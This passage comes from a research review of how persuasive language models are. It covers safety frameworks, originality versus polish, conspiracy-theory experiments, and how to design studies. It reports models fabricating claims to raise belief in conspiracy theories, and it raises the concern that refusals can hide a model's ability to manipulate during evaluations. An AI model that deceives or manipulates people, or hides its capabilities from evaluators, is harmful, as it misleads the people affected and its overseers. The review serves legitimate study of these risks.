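The theory clearly explains why a persuader might reveal some facts and withhold others, but it fits policy debates less well. A chatbot that writes an argument hasn't committed to any rule about what it will reveal, and a simulated persuadee is not an ideal reasoner, as Cheng and You accept. In practice, they measure a change in the persuadee's stated opinion, much as Subjective Opinion does, so their benchmark has the same weakness.

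### What depends on the scores

Developers and regulators already use persuasion tests to make decisions. Dementaviciute and colleagues point to the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. They also cite version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, in which the developer added manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before release. Someone has to decide which test score would cross a threshold for manipulation. If the tests disagree most about the most capable models, that decision may depend largely on which test the developer chose.

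It also matters whether the threshold is for willingness to persuade or ability to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro could comply with nearly every request in FAR.AI's test and still fall below a threshold for ability if its arguments weren't unusually effective. A more worrying case is a model that could manipulate people very well but refuses to. It would get a low score on the test, and the danger would become obvious only if somebody found a way around the refusals.

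OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked it as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company would stop evaluating persuasion specifically, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk.

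Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes part of OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion from the framework, that the company already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards. Mowshowitz objects to the removal and thinks including persuasion was one of the best things about the earlier framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its existing rules.

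A better defence of OpenAI's decision is that the "medium" grade didn't mean much. If a model's rank depends on whether the task is to win a donation or defend an opinion, a single grade for persuasion is close to arbitrary. But the explanation Mowshowitz quotes is about permission and safeguards, which affect only what a model will do for its users. The main reason to test ability is to find out how much harm a model could do if the safeguards failed.

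A model's ability to persuade and its tendency to refuse can be tested separately. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk being studied and reporting refusals separately from success, including indirect refusals that a simple search for apologies would miss. Academics usually have access only to finished models, but a developer can also test a model before its final safety training, when it will attempt most tasks, as OpenAI did with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Comparing that version with the released one would show a regulator how persuasive the model can be and how much of the released version's low score comes from refusals.

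## Whether originality makes a message more persuasive

A language model's message might change someone's mind because of the information it carries, the originality of its idea, or the quality of its writing. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the three separately. No published experiment appears to have done this with messages from a language model. The closest studies vary one or two of them, usually along with something else.

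### The closest studies of language models

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024) looked at models' explanations of why one debate argument was better than another. Explanations that contained something novel seemed more persuasive, possibly because they were longer. Novelty made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for length. GPT-4 rated how persuasive the explanations were, so the result shows what GPT-4 rated highly in 2024 and not what changes people's minds.

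*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the content of legal arguments from the skill with which a model presents them. Two copies of a model argued a case before another model acting as judge, and only one copy received a summary of the arguments from the original case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. Both copies were equally fluent, so the good content of the arguments must have helped. But lawyers had already made those arguments, so the study doesn't show that original content is more persuasive.

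The best evidence about polish comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which British adults wrote a paragraph about a political proposal. A model then wrote another paragraph from the same person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the person could edit it. When 7,996 other people read samples of both, the model's paragraphs shifted their opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the paragraphs people wrote themselves.

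The models' paragraphs may have persuaded people because of the reasons they added, and not only because they were better written. Both paragraphs expressed the same person's opinion, but earlier readers had rated the models' paragraphs 23.4 points higher for informativeness and only 9.5 points higher for clarity. A model given only a person's rating of a proposal, such as 80 out of 100, has to supply all the reasons for that rating itself.

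Röttger and colleagues also found that the models' advantage rose to 2.87 points where readers perceived the two versions very differently, and disappeared where they perceived them similarly. They conclude that the change in perception makes the writing persuasive. But the models changed perceptions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the 2.87-point advantage may partly be due to those paragraphs being easy to beat.

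Two other studies suggest that novelty might help hold people's attention. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that when people and a model wrote together, surprising contributions had more influence on the text that followed. The study calculated influence as novelty minus a score for how quickly the new material disappeared, so part of this relationship comes from the formula itself. People can also continue someone's story without agreeing with them.

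In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models became less persuasive over successive interactions, while human persuaders did not. Repetitive phrasing may be one reason, which would mean that a style becomes less persuasive as it becomes familiar. People may also have grown more resistant to the models' incorrect claims, since those who had resisted a deceptive model once were much less likely to go along with it later.

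### Creative advertising

Marketing researchers have far more evidence about creativity, although it concerns adverts. *When and How Advertising Creativity Works* (Rosengren, Eisend and colleagues, 2020) combined 878 results from 67 papers and found that creative adverts reliably improved consumers' responses. The researchers define creativity as originality together with appropriateness, and they advise advertisers to invest in both. Their result therefore doesn't show what originality would achieve without appropriateness.

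One proposed explanation is that creativity acts as a signal. For example, a customer who can't judge a mattress before buying it may take an inventive advert as a sign that the company is competent or has made an effort. The effects of creativity were stronger for purchases that people think about carefully, which fits this explanation. If it is right, language models could weaken the effect, because customers who know that anyone can generate an inventive advert for a few pence will no longer see one as a sign of effort.

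Van Berlo, Meijers and colleagues later studied adverts that use an everyday object as their medium, such as beach showers that Sprite made to look like drinks dispensers. In *When the Medium Is the Message*, they found that such adverts had a positive effect overall compared with traditional ones. According to Contagious' *Strategist's Digest*, the adverts worked especially well when the object was a metaphor for the product, so an unusual advert seems to do better when it also makes sense.

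"Persuasion" in that analysis included liking the advert, liking the brand, intending to buy the product and intending to share the message. Someone can enjoy an advert like the Sprite shower that looks like a soda machine without believing anything new about Sprite. Changing a person's politics or religion with an original message is probably much harder.

### Sentences that only sound deep

An unusual sentence can impress people even if it has no meaning. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took ten statements from websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences. One was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". They asked 279 students to rate how profound each statement was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

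These sentences help separate the possible causes because they are new and grammatical but contain no information. The ratings suggest that a sentence can seem deep without expressing an idea. They may exaggerate this effect, since four of the scale's five options are degrees of profundity and the students were invited to think about what each sentence might mean. Nobody asked whether the students saw imagination differently afterwards, so the study doesn't show that meaningless sentences change beliefs.

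A high rating for a meaningless sentence is also ambiguous, because some people may find any solemn sentence profound, while others may be impressed by meaningless ones in particular. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* separates these tendencies by including sentences with a real point, such as one about a river that cuts through rock by persistence and not by power. In earlier studies, people who rated such sentences highly also tended to rate meaningless ones highly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.52. A test therefore needs both kinds of sentence to show whether someone can tell them apart.

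The same distinction helps explain how language models rate such sentences. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, asked GPT-4 and several smaller models to rate 30 of the meaningless sentences. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. It also rated mundane and motivational sentences higher than people did, by a similar amount, so it may have told the three kinds apart about as well as people but used higher numbers for all of them.

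Most of the smaller models overrated the meaningless sentences more than the other sentences. Showing GPT-4 a few rated examples lowered its ratings of the meaningless sentences to the human level, but asking it to reason step by step did not. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, anyone who uses an LLM judge to score depth or originality should include some meaningless sentences to check that it gives them low scores.

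### Conversations about conspiracy theories

If an impressive style were enough to change beliefs, a model should be able to persuade people without facts. The psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues have tested this in experiments on conspiracy theories. Each participant describes a theory they believe and rates their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model argues against it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

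| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. Without facts, the model used many more stories and metaphors, but belief fell only about a third as far. The instruction banned reasoning as well as evidence, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

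A story may well add to an argument even if it can't replace one. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed 963,253 online comments and found that the odds of changing the original poster's mind were 86% higher when a comment told a story, after adjusting for the comment's length and author. Those comments could also contain facts, and their writers chose when to tell a story.

The shorter replies had about half as many words and a third fewer claims than the standard ones, but were at least as persuasive. This counts somewhat against one of the explanations Hackenburg and colleagues offer, that each extra claim adds to persuasion. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it could easily have missed a modest loss in persuasiveness.

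A second experiment, with 903 people, gives indirect evidence about whether arguments have to be new to the listener to persuade. Participants said how much they had already heard or discussed the case against their theory. Those who had heard a lot changed their minds about as much as those who had heard little. If the model's arguments worked mainly because they were unfamiliar, we would expect them to have less effect on people who had heard a lot. However, those people may not have heard the particular arguments that the model used.

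*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and had the model argue for the theory in half of the conversations. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants rated the promoting model higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before, at 6.15 out of 10 compared with 5.14 for the opposing model.

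Yet the promoting model wasn't significantly more persuasive on average, and it moved only 7% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 16% for the opposing model. Seeming to offer more new information gave it no clear advantage here, although the two models also argued for opposite conclusions, which could have affected the results.

Telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use accurate arguments made it much less effective at raising belief but barely changed its success at reducing belief. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it was allowed to lie, but by only 4.6 when it was told to be accurate. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it complied, it had only 64% of the effect it had when allowed to lie.

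Invented evidence is original in a sense, because nobody has published it before, so the accuracy rule might have made the model less persuasive by making it less inventive. But the most inventive models weren't the most persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. This is only weak evidence that fabrication isn't what makes the models persuasive, because they differ in many other ways.

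Earlier work found that reductions in conspiracy belief lasted at least two months. We don't know how long the increases would have lasted, because a second conversation corrected the false claims as soon as the experiment ended. In the first experiment, this correction left people 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

New conspiracy theories are a harder test for a model that relies on facts, because little is known in the days after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the model reduced belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, compared with a chat about something else.

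In both experiments, the conversation did better than a written list of the known facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. In conversations after the assassination attempt on Trump, the model used fewer facts and logical arguments than it did with older conspiracy theories. It asked more questions and more often advised people not to draw conclusions while so little was known. So supplying facts doesn't explain the whole effect, but these other techniques aren't original either, since good teachers have long used them.

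### Familiar ideas in a new arrangement

These experiments mostly test ideas that already have a following. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain how an idea gains a following in the first place. Its example is successionism, the view that the replacement of humanity by AI is desirable, heroic or inevitable.

The argument draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. An idea can spread because it improves people's predictions, as a rule about rain clouds does, or because it resolves a conflict between two existing beliefs. For example, someone might work on advanced AI, suspect that it could end in catastrophe, and still want to think of themselves as a good person. If many people feel this tension, a story that relieves it will appeal to them. The story has to present AI developers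 as heroes on the right side of history and promise a good future.

According to the essay, people usually arrive at such a story by trial and error. They combine familiar ideas, most of the combinations fail, and a few spread. The ideas behind successionism include disgust at human cruelty, moral arguments against racism that people extend to machines, and the belief that nobody can stop progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described future machines as our "mind children". On this account, an ideology can succeed even if it is false and contains no new ideas.

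If the essay is right, a language model wouldn't need original ideas to produce a successful ideology. The spiral personas fit this account fairly well, since their mysticism was familiar but their users still felt they had discovered something.

But the theory is much easier to apply to an ideology that has already succeeded than to one that hasn't. An AI developer could relieve the same tension by deciding that the risk is small, or that careful companies should build AI before careless ones do. The essay mentions both justifications and says that successionism is less common, but it gives no way to predict which of the three will become most popular.

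Its one testable claim is that the tension is strongest among people close to AI development. A survey could compare AI developers with people who know just as much about the risks but work in another field. If successionism were equally common in both groups, the tension of building AI would be a poor explanation for it.

A more basic problem is that a new combination of old ideas can itself be creative, and this is the first of Boden's kinds of creativity. Using the language of civil rights to make the defence of humanity look like bigotry is an unexpected move, whatever its merits. The essay therefore gives reasons to think that an ideology can do without new ideas, but these reasons do not show that it can do without a new combination of old ones.

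Researchers could test whether the arrangement of ideas matters by finding people who feel a particular tension and giving them the same ideas either separately or as one story. If only the story relieved the tension, originality would have helped by meeting a need, not just by being unusual, much as an inventive advert works because it suits the product.

### Separating originality from good writing

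A factorial experiment could separate the effect of an original idea from the effect of good writing. Researchers would prepare four versions of a message, one for each combination of a familiar or original idea with plain or polished writing. All four would contain the same facts and number of words. Each participant would read one randomly assigned version, and a control group would read about something else. The table gives invented results, in points of belief change compared with the control group.

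| | Plain writing | Polished writing |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar idea | 4 | 7 |
| Original idea | 5 | 12 |

Polished writing adds 3 points to the familiar idea and 7 to the original one, for an average effect of 5. Originality adds 1 point when the writing is plain and 5 when it is polished, for an average effect of 3. The interaction is 4 points (7 − 3), which is how much more polish helps the original idea than the familiar one. In this example, an original idea has little advantage unless it is well written.

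The plain, familiar message and the polished, original one differ by 8 points. Polish alone accounts for 3 of those points, originality alone accounts for 1, and the other 4 appear only when a message has both. Someone who compared only these two messages might credit the whole difference to originality.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used this kind of design with chatbots. Its experiment with 407 people independently varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it used details about the user's situation. The neutral assistant that didn't use those details was the most persuasive, which a study testing only a warm, tailored assistant would not have shown.

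An experiment on originality would need to be larger. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 350 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point average effect of originality. Detecting the 4-point interaction would take nearly 800 per version, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and is estimated less precisely.

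Preparing the messages would probably be harder than finding the participants. Suppose the topic is whether secondary schools should start later, and every version uses the same facts about when teenagers sleep. The familiar version could argue that tired pupils learn less. The original version would have to use those facts to make an argument that experts couldn't trace to an earlier source. The experiment would also need many ideas of each kind, because with only one original idea, researchers couldn't tell whether readers responded to its originality or to something else about it.

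Röttger and colleagues found that models made writers seem different even when asked only to rewrite or improve a full paragraph. An editor who doesn't know which ideas are meant to be original should therefore polish the messages, and other readers should check that the editor hasn't added or removed any reasons.

Even then, the original ideas might persuade people because they are better arguments, not because they are new. Researchers could test this by giving everybody the same idea but letting half of them read a neutral description of it a week earlier. The idea would be equally good in both groups but new to only one. Since the description might persuade some people by itself, the researchers would have to measure belief again just before the main message.

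Researchers could add information as a third factor by writing each message twice, once with a few facts and once with many. This would make eight versions. If the messages were all the same length, those with more facts would have less room for anything else.

### Measuring a change of worldview

A belief scale could still miss the effect of an idea such as the one in *Hypnocracy*, which changes how a reader interprets the news in general. One way to detect such a change is to ask about events that happened after the person encountered the idea. Costello and colleagues did this after the conversations about Trump and Kirk in their study. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. People who had talked to the debunking model had about half the control group's odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second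 incident.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month after the conversations, was less encouraging. 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on their suspicions about it. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower among those who had talked to the debunking model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to 6.6. This is only weak evidence that the conversations changed people's wider outlook.

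Researchers can also ask about related beliefs that the conversation never mentioned. When Costello and colleagues had a model promote or attack one conspiracy theory, belief in other theories moved in the same direction. For an idea such as hypnocracy, researchers could wait several weeks after participants read about it, then ask them to explain ten recent news stories in their own words. People who didn't know what each participant had read would count how many explanations used the idea. This would show whether readers apply the idea unprompted, whereas asking about it directly would remind them of it.

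Effects on behaviour need to be measured separately from effects on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a model's effects on the two. In one of its experiments, how much people felt they had learned was strongly related to changes in attitude (0.85) but not to changes in behaviour (−0.16). So an idea could change what someone does without much changing their stated opinions, or the reverse.

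A belief system that is supposed to spread also needs people to pass it on. In their final experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say whether they would share it. Arguing against a theory greatly changed what people would share, but arguing for it changed little, even with models that were good at increasing private belief. A model may therefore convince people of an idea that they don't repeat to others.

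Ethics limits how far researchers can take such experiments. Costello and colleagues didn't let anyone publish the posts, and they corrected the models' false claims immediately. Correction works well for a specific claim, but it is harder to know what to correct once someone has started to see all news as a form of hypnosis. Correcting the idea immediately also prevents researchers from measuring whether its effects last.

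Researchers could reduce the risk by testing ideas that are accurate or harmless but little known, and by excluding people with a history of psychosis. They could also warn participants that a model will try to change how they see the world. In *Just the Facts*, a warning of this kind made little difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, a gap well within the margin of error. But that warning concerned a single belief, and people may be more guarded about their whole outlook.

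Converting people to a harmful doctrine and waiting six months to measure the effects would be unacceptable, even with a warning. Researchers can instead run simulations with AI agents or study people who have already adopted the doctrine. But agents may not respond as people do, and people who chose the doctrine themselves may have been unusually receptive to it from the start.
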